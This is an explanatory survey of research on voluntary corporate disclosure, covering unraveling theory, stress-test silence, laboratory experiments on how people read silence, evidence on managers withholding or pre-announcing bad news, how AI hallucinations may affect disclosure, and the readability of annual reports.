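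If the theory is right, studies that look for a simple negative relationship between proprietary costs and disclosure should produce mixed results, as they have. The theory may also explain why companies buy environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings that are widely criticized as expensive and unreliable, since a company looks worse with no rating than with a noisy one.

### When investors don't know what the manager wants

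Eti Einhorn's 2007 paper on voluntary disclosure relaxed premise 4 by making investors unsure of the manager's objective. Managers may want a low share price if they plan to buy the company or are about to receive stock options priced at the current market value.

A small chance of such a motive is enough to keep many firms silent. Suppose that every manager is informed and can disclose for free, that firm values are again spread evenly from $0 to $100 million, and that 10% of managers secretly want a low price. Managers who want a high price hide values below the silence price, while the others hide values above it. The silence price is then $25 million, with 22.5% of firms silent because their news is bad and 7.5% because it is good. The hidden good news raises the average value of silent firms, and therefore the price of those with bad news, much as uninformed firms do in Dye's model.

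### When the best banks stop disclosing

In most of these models, the best firms disclose and the worst stay silent. *Inside and outside information* (Quigley and Walther, 2017) shows how the best may be the first to stay silent. Its main example is a bank in a financial crisis. Investors will withdraw their money, causing a bank run, unless they expect the bank's assets to be worth at least some amount, say $60 billion. The average bank's assets are worth less than that, so investors will run unless they get good news. Proving its value costs a bank less than a run would.

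Without other information, banks worth at least $60 billion disclose and survive, and the rest face runs. Now suppose the regulator is about to publish the results of a stress test, a noisy assessment of how sound each bank is. A bank worth $95 billion is confident that its result will reassure investors, so it stays silent and avoids the cost of disclosing. Silent banks are now worth more on average, so a less impressive test result is enough to prevent a run. A bank worth $85 billion can then stay silent too, which raises the average again. Quigley and Walther call this reverse unraveling.

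Because of this process, a slightly more accurate stress test can cause a sudden collapse in what banks reveal, and investors may end up knowing less overall. This isn't always bad, because strong banks that stay silent give weak ones some protection from runs. Quigley and Walther recommend that stress tests in a crisis be informative enough to encourage this silence. But in a market like Akerlof's, where it is best for buyers to know everything, the regulator may do better to publish very little so that sellers keep disclosing.

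The argument depends on banks having to decide before they see the test result. If they could wait, a strong bank with an unlucky result would publish its proof. Quigley and Walther defend this assumption by arguing that investors react very quickly to a failed test, while audited evidence takes much longer to prepare. Their model also predicts that firms financed by debt are more likely to stay silent in this way than firms financed by shares. A lender gets back no more than the agreed payments, however well the firm does, so an excellent firm gains little by proving to a lender that it is better than a good one.

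### How the option to hide failure encourages gambling

Withholding can also change what firms do, which violates premise 6, that the firm did not choose what there is to know. In the previous section's example, the option to hide failures led a manager to gamble instead of choosing a better safe project. Ben-Porath and colleagues also prove that the manager's average payoff is at least half of what the best project would bring, if all outcomes are worth at least zero and the manager has some chance of getting early proof of the result.

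The loss can be almost half. Suppose a gamble pays $100 million with 1% probability and nothing otherwise, so it is worth $1 million on average, while a safe project would pay $1.98 million. The manager has only a 1% chance of getting early proof, and investors expect the gamble, so they value a silent firm at about $0.99 million.

The choice of project affects the early share price only if proof arrives. In that case, the manager would show a value of $1.98 million with the safe project. With the gamble, the manager has a 1% chance of showing $100 million, and otherwise hides the failure and keeps the $0.99 million price. The average price is also $1.98 million, so the manager has no reason to switch to the safe project, even though it is worth almost twice as much as the gamble.

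For a manager who cares only about the early share price, the guaranteed share of the best payoff is 1/(2 − *e*), where *e* is the chance of early proof. This share is about a half when proof is rare and two-thirds when it arrives half the time. When proof is certain to arrive, the manager is guaranteed the full payoff, because investors then know that the manager is informed and the classic unraveling occurs. The guarantee also rises if the manager cares about the real outcome. A manager who gives that outcome a quarter of the weight, and the early share price the rest, is guaranteed at least three-quarters of the best payoff.

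All of this can happen even when the manager and the shareholders want the same thing. On average, investors correctly adjust for the strategy, so the manager gains nothing from it and would be better off with no control over what the company discloses.

The bias reverses if the evidence is held by a challenger who wants investors to think badly of the project, such as a rival for the manager's job. The challenger reveals failures and hides successes, so the manager becomes too cautious. The damage can then be much worse, because a manager who cares only about the early share price may get an arbitrarily small fraction of the best payoff. If the manager and the challenger are equally likely to have evidence, the two biases cancel and the manager chooses the best project.

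## Do readers treat silence as bad news?

Most people treat silence as bad news, but they underestimate how bad it is. This matters for premise 5, the skeptical inference, which even the models of costly disclosure assume. The premise is hard to test in real markets because a firm may also stay silent to avoid a cost or because it has no information. In a laboratory, economists can make disclosure free and tell everyone that the sender is informed, so if unraveling fails, the players' reasoning is the most likely explanation.

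### A guessing game with five numbers

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) used a game much like the five-firm example. A computer draws a secret number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and shows it to the sender. The sender can report the number or skip, but can't lie or be vague. The receiver then guesses the number, to the nearest half. Receivers earn more the closer their guess is to the number, and senders earn more the higher the guess is. In equilibrium, every sender with a 2 or higher reports it, and a receiver who sees no report guesses 1.

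At Harvard, 324 people each played 45 rounds with changing, anonymous partners. Some learned the secret number after every round, and others never did. The table compares two groups in which everyone switched randomly between sender and receiver.

| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Senders who reported a 1 | 11% | 11% |
| Senders who reported a 2 | 43% | 50% |
| Senders who reported a 3 | 78% | 85% |
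| Senders who reported a 4 | 93% | 96% |
| Senders who reported a 5 | 93% | 95% |
| Average number after silence | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Average guess after silence | 2.28 | 1.90 |

Nearly all senders with a 4 or 5 disclosed it, but unraveling stalled at 2, where more than half stayed silent. A sender with a 2 does better by staying silent if she expects receivers to guess 2.28. Receivers were wrong to guess 2.28 rather than 1.80, but guessing 1, as the theory prescribes, would also have been a mistake, since many silent senders had a 2 or a 3.

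After the last round, Jin and colleagues asked the players what they thought the others had done. In the group without feedback, senders estimated that receivers had guessed 2.14 on average after silence, which was close to the actual average. Receivers were less accurate, estimating that 28% of senders with a 2 had reported it, when 43% had. The same people played both roles, so they exploited other players' trust as senders but were too trusting as receivers. A possible reason is that the receiver's task is harder. A receiver has to imagine what the sender would have done with each of the five numbers, while a sender already knows the number.

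The mistake persisted when the game changed. When Jin and colleagues multiplied the payoffs by ten, receivers lost about the same share of what they could have earned. With ten secret numbers instead of five, the average guess after silence was 3.42, while the secret number averaged 2.62 in those rounds. Jin and colleagues also repeated the game with 212 people at New York University, who guessed 0.45 too high after silence, compared with 0.48 at Harvard. Kindness toward the sender doesn't seem to explain the high guesses. When 26 of the New York players guessed again with no money at stake for the sender, their guesses rose slightly, although this sample is too small to show much.

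Receivers also differed widely from one another, which the averages don't show. Most came close to either judging silence correctly or treating all five numbers as still equally likely. A share price therefore depends a lot on which kind of investor does the trading.

Repeated feedback helped most. In the last 15 rounds, receivers with feedback guessed 1.50 after silence, when the average number was 1.46. Those without feedback guessed 2.09, when the average was 1.67. In the revised paper, Jin and colleagues found that information on what share of senders disclose at each level of quality had no significant effect on either guesses or disclosure, although an early account of the experiments on VoxEU had recommended giving it to consumers.

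Investors get feedback of mixed quality. An analyst who covers a company for years can see whether weak earnings tend to follow quarters without guidance. But outsiders rarely find out what a silent manager knew at the time, so they are often more like the players who never saw the number.

### Experiments with auctions

Earlier experiments came closer to the theory. Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey (1989) had sellers choose whether to disclose an asset's quality before buyers bid for it. Jin and colleagues report that both the prices and the quality of the undisclosed assets unraveled. Forsythe, Lundholm and Rietz (1999) also found that sellers' reports converged to the predicted pattern. King and Wallin (1991) tested premise 3 by adding the possibility that the seller had no information, as in Dye's model. However, a recent literature review lists the 1989 and 1991 experiments among those in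 which senders concealed more than the theory predicts, so the unraveling in these markets was probably incomplete.

Learning is a more likely explanation for the difference than competition between buyers. Buyers who overpay lose money and learn from it, much like the players who saw the secret number after each round. This is only an inference, because the experiments differ in many other ways. Competition is a less obvious explanation because the highest bidder wins an auction, so a single naive buyer can keep the price of an undisclosed asset too high. In the stock market, skeptical investors can also push a price down by selling, which a bidder in an auction can't do.

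Senders may be partly responsible for incomplete unraveling. Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2015) replaced the receiver with a computer that followed a fixed rule, so senders had no naive person to exploit. Senders still concealed more than theory predicts.

### Choosing which evidence to show

A company usually has many facts to choose from, so it can make a good impression without staying silent. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) tested this with 414 students. An urn is equally likely to be red or yellow and contains balls marked A, B, C or D. In the red urn, 45% of the balls are As and 10% are Ds, and in the yellow urn these shares are reversed. The sender sees the color of the urn and some balls drawn from it, and may show the receiver either one ball or up to three, depending on the version. The receiver then states the probability that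 the urn is red, and the sender earns more the higher that probability is.

The next table covers the versions in which the sender could show one ball. In the grades, an A counts as 4 and a D as 1, and a hidden ball counts as a D. The last column gives the calculated probability that the urn is red after the receiver sees an A, assuming senders always show their best ball.

| Balls the sender saw | Senders who showed a ball | Average grade | Chance of red after an A |
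|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 2.31 | 82% |
| 10 | 100% | 3.63 | 60% |
| 50 | 100% | 3.61 | 50% |

A third of senders hid their ball when they had only one to show. When they had ten or fifty to choose from, none stayed silent, but what they showed was much less informative. Fifty draws from a yellow urn include at least one A more than 99% of the time, so an A chosen from fifty balls reveals almost nothing about the urn's color.

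Selection can make evidence more informative. When senders can show three balls, the theory predicts that receivers will learn more from the best three of ten than from three drawn at random. A red urn produces at least three As in ten draws about 90% of the time, and a yellow urn only 7% of the time, so three As are strong evidence of a red urn. If the sender has fifty balls, even a yellow urn produces at least three As 89% of the time, so the evidence is weak.

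Farina and colleagues found that receivers rightly became more skeptical when senders had more balls to choose from, but were still too optimistic in every version of the experiment. Their mistakes were about as large with selected evidence as with hidden evidence, but selection did more damage overall because it was far more common. A minority of senders limited this damage by refusing to show their best balls when the urn was yellow.

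These receivers saw the full facts after every round but stayed too optimistic. Feedback may have been less useful here because each ball was only a clue. A receiver who wrongly guessed red could blame bad luck, which wasn't possible in the game with five numbers.

The receivers also knew how many balls the sender had seen, and investors often lack that kind of information. Someone reading three impressive growth figures in a company's presentation may not know how many figures the company had to choose from. A law requiring the company to publish three figures wouldn't help, because the company already publishes three.

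### Films, salad dressing and restaurant kitchens

The evidence from consumer markets is similar, although it is harder to tell why sellers there stay silent. Film distributors sometimes release a film without showing it to critics first. Jin and colleagues summarize a 2012 study by Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, who found that distributors do this with their weaker films and that audiences don't fully realize it. Some people therefore buy tickets they wouldn't have bought if they had interpreted the missing reviews correctly.

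Mathios (2000) studied how compulsory nutrition labels affected the market for salad dressing. Before labels became compulsory, many foods carried no nutritional information, even though a maker of low-fat dressing had an obvious reason to advertise its fat content. Many restaurants also didn't post their hygiene grades unless the law required it.

*Incomplete Disclosure: Evidence of Signaling and Countersignaling*, a 2018 study by Bederson and colleagues, names another possible reason for the restaurants not posting their grades. In countersignaling, the best sellers stay silent to distinguish themselves from merely good ones. Suppose diners also read reviews. An excellent restaurant can count on its reviews to convince them that its kitchen is clean, while a decent restaurant has to post its grade. If diners then come to associate posted grades with restaurants that need to post them, the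 excellent restaurant does better by not posting. Strong banks in the stress-test model stay silent for a related reason.

If countersignaling is common, diners are right not to assume the worst about a restaurant with no grade in its window. The restaurant evidence is therefore a weaker sign of naivety than the film evidence, where the silent sellers had worse products.

Jin and colleagues expect voluntary disclosure to work best for qualities that buyers discover quickly, such as whether a cereal is crunchy. Buyers may not discover other qualities, such as how much fat is in a salad dressing, even after years of eating it.

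### Do AI readers help?

AI can read far more company reports than any person can, and analysts already rely on it. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, studied Italy's month-long ban on ChatGPT. Italian analysts used less AI during the ban and issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies. But Li, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *The Promise and Peril of Generative AI*, had GPT forecast earnings after companies published their results, and found that the quality of its quantitative reasoning varied substantially with the context.

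When a company is silent, an AI system may invent a disclosure. *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing*, a paper Bertomeu has presented, models what happens when investors rely on such a system. In the model, some investors read company news themselves and may miss it. Others use an AI system that never misses a disclosure but hallucinates a figure when the company is silent. The figure is drawn from the same range as real firm values, and the investor can't tell whether it is real.

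Suppose again that firms' values are spread evenly from $0 to $100 million, and that human readers never miss anything. If only humans read the news, unraveling is complete. If AI does half of the reading, firms worth less than about $29 million stay silent. If AI does all of it, every firm worth less than the $50 million average stays silent.

This happens for two reasons. First, silence becomes safer because hallucinations can make a silent firm look as if it had disclosed. For example, the AI system may report a value of $80 million for a silent firm worth $20 million. Second, disclosure becomes less rewarding because investors know about these hallucinations and discount real disclosures. When AI does half of the reading, an investor who uses it will pay only about $61 million for a firm that truthfully reports a value of $80 million. Investors can still spot some hallucinations, such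 as a reported value of $10 million, because no firm would disclose a value that low.

To check that hallucinations of this kind occur, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 for the 2020 earnings forecasts of 100 companies, 100 times each. Half of the companies had issued no forecast, but the model invented one 61.5% of the time. For the other half, it failed to give a forecast 23.3% of the time, which doesn't fit the assumption that AI never misses a disclosure.

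The main test uses the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The researchers couldn't see who was using AI, so they looked at the analysts covering each company. They compared 525 companies that had at least one analyst with technical skills or a technical degree to 727 companies that had no such analyst. Their method, difference-in-differences, measures how much more one group changed than the other, which removes any trend common to both.

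In an average quarter, 33.8% of companies issued at least one management forecast. After the launch, this share fell by 6.7 percentage points in the first group relative to the second. The paper's headline figure of a 19.8% fall is this drop divided by the 33.8% average. The two groups had moved together in the seven quarters before the launch, and the gap opened one quarter after it. The gap was wider among companies with foreign operations, where an AI system has more unrelated information to confuse with a disclosure. The market also absorbed earnings news faster when it came with a forecast, but the researchers found no significant improvement in how much information share prices contained overall.

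The researchers admit they can't fully rule out other explanations without randomly assigning AI to investors. For example, companies with technically trained analysts may have been more affected by AI in their own business, which would make their earnings harder to forecast. The researchers also can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of other AI tools released soon afterward.

The measure of AI use is also weak. It relies on a survey in which 46% of workers with science or engineering degrees used generative AI at work, compared with 40% of those with degrees in business, economics or communication. Many analysts without technical training probably have business or economics degrees, so the two groups' analysts may have differed little in their use of AI. A six-percentage-point difference seems too small to explain a 19.8% fall in forecasts, unless managers reacted very strongly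 to it.

Even if the finding is right, it may not apply to better AI systems. In one extension of the model, the AI system sometimes correctly reports that the company disclosed nothing. Investors who read the news themselves can't be sure of this, because they may have missed something. If a reliable AI system reports no disclosure, investors know that the company chose to stay silent, and they value it less. If hallucinations are rare enough compared with human oversights, companies disclose more when investors use AI to read the news.

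## Do managers hold back bad news or get ahead of it?

Managers do both. Many withhold bad news while the problem might still go away, and some then warn investors shortly before the next earnings report would reveal it. Researchers disagree about how common each practice is, mainly because they can't see what a silent manager knows.

Most of the evidence comes from guidance, the forecasts that companies are free to give or withhold. Each forecast is dated, so researchers can measure how the share price responded. The later earnings report shows the actual result, even if the company gave no forecast. This makes guidance a natural place to test premise 2 (disclosure is free) and premise 3 (outsiders know that the firm is informed), since real managers may face disclosure costs or have nothing to disclose.

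Researchers usually define news relative to the consensus, the average of analysts' forecasts. If analysts expect earnings of $1.00 a share and the manager expects $0.80, the manager has bad news, even if $0.80 would be a record. The theories differ on what happens next.

| Main influence on the manager | News that companies forecast | Share price after silence |
|---|---|---|
| The same disclosure cost for every firm | Only news above a threshold | Falls |
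| Investors don't know whether the manager is informed | Only news above a threshold | Falls, but less if managers are often uninformed |
| Disclosure costs that vary and that investors can't see | All kinds, but good news more often | Falls, but less if costs vary widely |
| Fear of lawsuits over hidden bad news | Mostly bad news | Rises |

The last row follows from the setting in Marinovic and Varas (2016), where hiding bad news can be very expensive. Toyota, for example, paid $1.2 billion to settle a criminal investigation into how it had handled unintended acceleration in its cars. If managers rush to publish bad news for fear of such penalties, investors can take silence as a good sign.

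Hummel and colleagues also predict which bad news managers will hide. A manager who only wants a high share price will disclose moderately bad news and hide the worst. A manager whose interests roughly match those of investors will disclose the worst and hide moderately bad news, because overlooking a disaster harms investors far more than overlooking a small problem. As of 2017, nobody had tested this prediction.

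### Signs of hoarding

Kothari, Shu and Wysocki (2009), in *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?*, compared how strongly share prices react to good and bad news. Suppose a manager has good news worth $2 a share and hints at it, so the price rises by $1.50 before the announcement. The announcement then adds only $0.50. If the manager instead has $2 of bad news and keeps it secret as long as possible, the price falls by the full $2 when it comes out. Kothari and colleagues found that prices did react more strongly to bad news, and concluded that managers, on average, delay it.

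In 2006, Li Jin and Stewart Myers proposed that some share prices crash because managers who have accumulated bad news eventually have to release it all at once. In 2009, Amy Hutton, Alan Marcus and Hassan Tehranian found that companies with more opaque accounts crashed more often, although the link weakened after Congress tightened financial reporting rules in 2002. They defined a crash as a week in which a share's return, after removing the effects of the market and the industry, was more than 3.09 standard deviations below its average. If returns followed a normal distribution, this would happen about once in 1,000 weeks. A crash shows that the news surprised investors, but it doesn't show that the manager was withholding it, because the manager may have been surprised too.

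*Do Managers Disclose or Withhold Bad News?* (2018) uses short selling to estimate what managers privately know. It measures residual short interest, the part of the short selling in a company's shares that the company's known characteristics don't explain. Companies with more of this unexplained short selling issued less bad-news guidance, the opposite of what we would expect if managers tended to disclose private bad news. The test depends on short sellers correctly identifying companies with hidden problems, which they often but not always do.

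*Voluntary Disclosure Incentives and Earnings Informativeness* provides similar evidence by comparing how much investors learn from compulsory earnings reports with how much they learn from other sources. The reports mattered more in bad-news quarters than in good-news quarters, and the difference was larger when managers hadn't volunteered the news beforehand. Some bad news evidently stays hidden until the company has to report its earnings.

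Executives describe their own behavior more favorably. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives for a 2005 paper. About 53% said their company released good and bad news equally fast, 27% said bad news came out faster, and 21% said good news did. Two-thirds of that last group said one reason was that bad news takes longer to analyze. But sales were shrinking by 0.9% at the companies that delayed bad news and growing by 9.4% at those that released it faster. So the companies that probably had the most bad news were also more likely to delay it.

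### Warnings and the fear of lawsuits

Skinner's *Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad News* (1994) gave the classic evidence for early warnings, using 93 NASDAQ companies from 1981 to 1990. Voluntary earnings disclosures were rare, at about one for every ten quarterly announcements. But companies warned of about 25% of large negative surprises in advance, compared with less than 10% of other results. Good news usually came as a number or range for the year's earnings, while bad news was usually a qualitative statement about the current quarter.

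He attributed this to managers' fear of lawsuits and damage to their reputation. In the United States, investors who bought shares while a company was hiding bad news can sue once the price falls. Suppose the hidden news makes the shares $3 too expensive, and investors buy 10 million of them each month. Every month of delay adds as much as $30 million to the losses investors could claim. An early warning limits the number of people who overpay.

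In the 2005 survey, 77% of the executives who release bad news faster said that doing so reduces the risk of lawsuits, and the same share said that it improves their company's reputation for transparency. But 46% of all the executives surveyed said that limiting voluntary disclosure helps them avoid lawsuits if results fall short of a forecast. Fear of lawsuits can therefore lead managers to issue warnings but also to avoid making optimistic forecasts.

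It is less clear whether warnings prevent lawsuits. Jennifer Francis, Donna Philbrick and Katherine Schipper found in 1994 that many companies facing shareholder lawsuits had warned investors early. But the companies most at risk of a lawsuit also have the most reason to warn, so this doesn't prove that warnings are useless. In 2005, Laura Field, Michelle Lowry and Susan Shu allowed for this and found some evidence that early disclosure deters certain kinds of lawsuits.

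Changes in the law provide a better test of whether fear of lawsuits affects guidance, because they alter the risk independently of a company's news. Houston, Lin, Liu and Wei (2019) found that companies issued fewer forecasts when legal changes reduced the risk of class actions, in which investors sue as a group, and more when the risk rose. But Bourveau, Lou and Wang (2018) found that companies issued more forecasts when state laws made it harder to bring derivative lawsuits, in which shareholders sue directors on the company's behalf. Class actions often accuse a company of hiding bad news, so they may give managers a stronger reason to warn investors than derivative lawsuits do.

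Managers may also release bad news early for a more selfish reason, which is to lower the share price just before they receive stock options. David Aboody and Ron Kasznik (2000) studied 2,039 option awards to chief executives at 572 companies that made awards on a fixed schedule. The executives couldn't easily change the award dates, but they could still choose when to release news. Share prices, analysts' forecasts and the companies' own guidance all suggested that they delayed good news until after the award and released bad news before it. Premise 4, that outsiders know which way the firm wants their beliefs to move, can fail here because an investor who doesn't check the award schedule may mistake the bad news for candor.

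### Why a large price drop doesn't prove hoarding

Price reactions to good and bad news can differ even if managers delay neither. *Earnings Preannouncement Strategies*, a 2000 paper, studied companies that informally announced their quarterly earnings shortly before the official report. Managers with bad news released essentially all of it in the early announcement, while those with good news released only about half.

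Suppose two managers learn on the same morning that their shares are mispriced by $2, and both make an announcement that afternoon. One has bad news and reveals all of it, and the price falls by $2. The other has good news and reveals half of it, and the price rises by $1. A researcher who looked only at these price changes might conclude that the first manager had been hoarding bad news, when in fact the second was holding back good news.

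Managers have a reason to release bad news early and save some good news for the official report. For the same total amount of news, companies whose official report disappointed had significantly lower returns over the whole period.

Skinner's results suggest that managers may mostly warn about large shortfalls and leave small ones for the earnings report. If so, the average warning contains more news than the average good forecast and should move the price more. Investors may also find bad forecasts more believable, since a manager rarely gains by inventing a problem. Hoarding bad news would produce Kothari and colleagues' result, but selective warnings and investors' greater trust in bad forecasts could also explain some of it.

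### Estimating what silent managers know

Researchers can use structural estimation to measure withholding without seeing the withheld news. They model how managers decide, then find the values of the model's unknown quantities that best reproduce the observed data.

Dye's model, in which some managers are uninformed, can be used to estimate how many firms are withholding news. In the earlier example with evenly spread values, when 25% of firms were uninformed, another 25% withheld their news, so half of all firms were silent. A researcher who sees that half of firms are silent can run the calculation in reverse and infer from the model that 25% of all firms are withholding. Marinovic (2020), in *Estimating Disclosure Models*, does the same with a bell curve. If half of firms are silent, his equations imply that 28% of all firms are uninformed and 22% are withholding. The researcher needs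 only to count the silent firms, but the estimate depends on the model being right. For example, this method will misclassify firms that are silent because disclosure is expensive.

Bertomeu, Ma and Marinovic (2020), in *How often do managers withhold information?*, applied a more elaborate version to annual earnings forecasts. They estimate that managers can't disclose 35% of the time, either because they are uninformed or because something else prevents it. When managers can disclose, they withhold 17% of the time. In 100 company-years, this means:

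- 35 in which the manager couldn't disclose
- 11 in which the manager could have disclosed but chose not to
- 54 in which the manager disclosed

So about a quarter of silent managers are hiding something (11 of 46, or 24%). This withholding increases investors' uncertainty about earnings by only 3%. The estimates also at least partly support premise 5, the skeptical inference. Managers' concern for the share price reduces withholding by a third, because investors become more suspicious of silence.

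### Why companies rarely change their habits

A company that forecasts its earnings one year will probably do so again the next. Zhou (2017), in *Disclosure Dynamics and Investor Learning*, studied 6,111 company-years from 2003 to 2014, at companies that had issued annual forecasts in at least two years. Those that forecast in one year were 64 percentage points more likely to forecast in the next than those that hadn't. The simple version of Dye's model can't explain this because it treats each year separately.

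Marinovic's dynamic version assumes that a manager who is informed this year will probably be informed next year. In his illustration, an uninformed manager has a 50% chance of being uninformed again, and an informed manager has a 20% chance of becoming uninformed. If a manager discloses, investors know she is informed, so they put the chance that she will have nothing to disclose next year at only 20%. If she stays silent, they put it higher, so silence next year would look less suspicious. She may therefore withhold news that would raise the share price today so that she has an excuse for silence later.

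In the 2005 survey, executives' most common reason for limiting voluntary disclosure, cited by 70%, was to avoid setting a precedent that would be hard to maintain.

In *The dynamics of concealment*, Bertomeu, Marinovic and colleagues (2022) estimated a model in which managers build reputations through their disclosures over time. They found that 80% of companies manage their information strategically, that managers know more than the market roughly half the time, and that companies conceal information roughly 40% of the time. Concealment increases the market's uncertainty by just under 8%, more than twice the 2020 estimate. Both papers use annual or similar earnings forecasts by American managers, so much of the difference probably comes from their assumptions about how managers behave.

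Zhou offers a different explanation for the persistence. Investors learn slowly how profitable a company is. If they underestimate its profitability, its manager gains by correcting them with a forecast, and may need to keep issuing forecasts for several years. In the published version of *Disclosure Dynamics and Investor Learning*, this slow learning accounts for 17% to 27% of the persistence, so most of it must have other causes.

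Zhou also found that share prices were lower after a year with no forecast than after one with a forecast, as most of the theories predict. But the silent companies were also less profitable, so investors may have been reacting to poor results they could see for themselves.

### When companies publish the bad news

Models with a fixed threshold can't explain why companies publish so much bad news. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu and colleagues, 2026), whose theory is described above, examines 19,060 company-years of annual earnings data. It measures news as the distance between a company's forecast and the consensus, in standard deviations of earnings. The average forecast was 0.21 above the consensus, so companies favored good news. But the forecasts ranged widely, and many were far below the consensus.

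To estimate disclosure costs, the researchers needed to know how good the news was at companies that stayed silent. They used the earnings those companies later reported, which equal what the manager expected plus an unpredictable error. The forecasts other companies published show how large this error usually is. The researchers then used a probit, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, to relate later earnings to the decision to forecast.

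The relationship between earnings news and the decision to forecast was surprisingly weak. The estimates imply that a company had a 34% chance of issuing a forecast if its earnings would match the consensus, 30% if they would be one standard deviation below it, and 38% if one standard deviation above. Correcting for the unpredictable error makes the effect somewhat larger, with managers forecasting about 28% of the time when they have typical bad news and about 40% when they have typical good news.

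In this model, most of the decision to disclose must be explained by something other than the news, called the disclosure cost. This cost averages 1.8 standard deviations of earnings and has a standard deviation of 4.0, whereas what managers expect to report varies by only 0.65. The implied cost is negative for about a third of company-years, so in those cases the company would rather disclose even if its share price fell a little. Because silence has so many possible causes, investors lower their valuation of a silent company by only 0.11.

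"Cost" here covers harm from rivals, but also fear of lawsuits, habit and having no forecast to give. Zhou, who assumed a fixed cost for each company, had the same problem. The average estimate was 5.7% of the share price at the start of the sample, or nearly half of a year's earnings, which is more than any company would lose by publishing a forecast. Zhou attributed the high estimate partly to reasons for silence that the model leaves out.

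The figures also depend on the assumption that disclosure costs are unrelated to the news. This is doubtful, since a company with an unusually profitable product may have both the best news and the most to lose by telling rivals about it. If costs and news rise together strongly enough, the same data would also fit a negative average cost. The finding that companies publish plenty of bad news doesn't depend on this assumption.

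### What makes managers wait

Managers may often hold back bad news at first and then disclose it shortly before results are due. The bad-news disclosures Skinner studied mostly concerned the current quarter, whose results would soon be public. A manager could have known about a problem for months, hoped it would pass, and issued a warning only when the next report was near. Skinner would be right to count this as an early warning, and Kothari and colleagues would also be right to count it as a delay.

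Fear of losing their jobs encourages managers to delay bad news. John Campbell, an accounting professor quoted in Terry College's *Why CEOs delay sharing bad news*, says that chief executives delay "in hopes that good news will come along to offset it." Waiting is sometimes sensible. If a lost customer has a 50% chance of being replaced by the end of the year, announcing the loss now would lower the share price, perhaps unnecessarily. Mukherjee, Wang and Okur (2026), in *Why Even the Best Managers Are Slow to Report Bad News*, studied how quickly companies report bad news relative to good news. They found that even the most competent managers often delay bad news, according to a summary by emlyon business school.

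Pay can have a similar effect. *Managers Pay Duration and Voluntary Disclosures* argues that shares awarded as pay may not align a manager's interests with those of shareholders if the manager can sell them soon. A manager who can sell next spring gains by hiding bad news until the summer, but if the shares must be held for five years, the manager will probably still own them when the news comes out.

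George Mason University's *'Nothing to see here'* (2025) describes research that found bad news came out faster at companies under closer scrutiny from short sellers, analysts and long-term institutional shareholders. Managers who see the news leaking may decide they have nothing left to gain by hiding it. This makes the evidence from short selling harder to interpret, because a large bet against a company may be a sign that its manager is hiding bad news and may also push the manager to disclose it.

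Earnings guidance probably makes managers look more forthcoming than they are about other matters. An earnings shortfall must appear in the accounts within months, so a manager who hides it can expect investors to find out and perhaps sue. Many other facts, such as an internal study that casts doubt on a product, may never appear in the accounts, so the manager has much less reason to disclose them early.

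## How do companies obscure bad news without omitting it?

Companies can write about bad news in language that is hard to follow, or draw attention away from it with a profit figure that they define themselves. Neither tactic would work in the classic model, because its receivers understand every message without effort. In practice, a fact on page 94 of an annual report is public, and outsiders can check it (premise 1), but they first have to find it and work out what it means. A reader who can't do that should at least suspect that the news is bad (premise 5, the skeptical inference). Obscurity therefore helps a company only if readers aren't suspicious enough.

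*Strategic complexity in disclosure* cites the investor Warren Buffett, who wrote in 1998 that some companies probably don't want readers to understand the subjects the companies are legally required to mention. The paper estimates that narrative text makes up about 80% of an annual report, which gives managers plenty of room to be obscure.

### Scoring a sentence

The most common measure of how hard a report is to read is the Fog index, developed by Robert Gunning. It estimates how many years of formal education a person needs to understand a text on first reading:

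Fog = 0.4 × (words per sentence + percentage of complex words)

In the Fog index, a complex word is one with three or more syllables. Scores of 12 to 14 are usually considered ideal, 14 to 18 difficult, and 18 or higher unreadable.

The sentence "The company's operating profit fell by a third last year because our two largest customers both moved to a competitor" has 20 words, of which four (company's, operating, customers and competitor), or 20%, are complex. Its score is 0.4 × (20 + 20) = 16, or "difficult". Changing those four words to "firm's", "trading", "clients" and "rival" lowers the score to 8, at the bottom of the scale, although the sentence is no easier to understand.

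*Measuring Readability in Financial Disclosures* (Loughran and McDonald, 2014) criticizes the Fog index mainly for treating words of three or more syllables as complex. Most such words in annual reports are ordinary business terms, such as "company", "operations" and "management", which don't confuse the reports' readers. The index also misses short words that many people don't know, such as "swap" and "lien".

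Loughran and McDonald recommend using the report's file size instead. After controlling for other differences between companies, they found that larger annual report files were followed by more volatile share prices, more disagreement among analysts and bigger earnings surprises. But file size is a crude measure of how well a company writes, because the file also contains exhibits and graphics, and a complicated business needs a longer report.

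### Do weak companies write harder reports?

Companies with lower earnings write longer annual reports that are harder to read, according to *Annual report readability, current earnings, and earnings persistence* (Li, 2008). A 2006 draft of the paper analyzed 55,719 annual reports filed from 1994 to 2004. The average report scored 19.4 on the Fog index, where higher scores mean harder text, compared with 15.2 for editorials in the Wall Street Journal. The median report was about 23,000 words long.

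The difference between weak and strong companies was tiny, though. Reports from companies with losses scored only 0.16 higher than those from profitable companies, while the gap between Reader's Digest and TIME magazine is about 2. This makes sense, because difficult prose can't hide a loss that the accounts already show.

Managers have more to gain by obscuring their company's prospects. Li found that profits were less likely to last when the report was hard to read. An extra dollar of profit this year predicted about five cents less profit next year at a company with a fairly hard-to-read report (a score of 20.2) than at one with a fairly readable report (18.4). The link was stronger at companies whose executives held many unexercised stock options and so had more to gain from a high share price. But hard-to-read reports didn't predict longer-lasting losses, which they should have done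 if managers also use difficult language to disguise lasting problems.

Li's other results are mixed evidence for deliberate concealment. Companies whose managers used more words such as "because" and "hence" had less persistent profits, and those managers may have been trying harder to explain something away. Psychologists have found that liars refer to themselves less often than people telling the truth, but managers of companies with low earnings referred to themselves more.

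Bad news may also take more explaining. A company that has closed two factories and renegotiated its debt has more to describe than one that had a quiet year. Bloomfield (2008) assessed several such explanations in a discussion of Li's paper. More recently, Siano and Wysocki found in *Primacy of Numbers* that the quantity of numbers in a text largely accounts for earlier findings about readability. Some of the research on unclear prose may therefore reflect how many figures companies provide.

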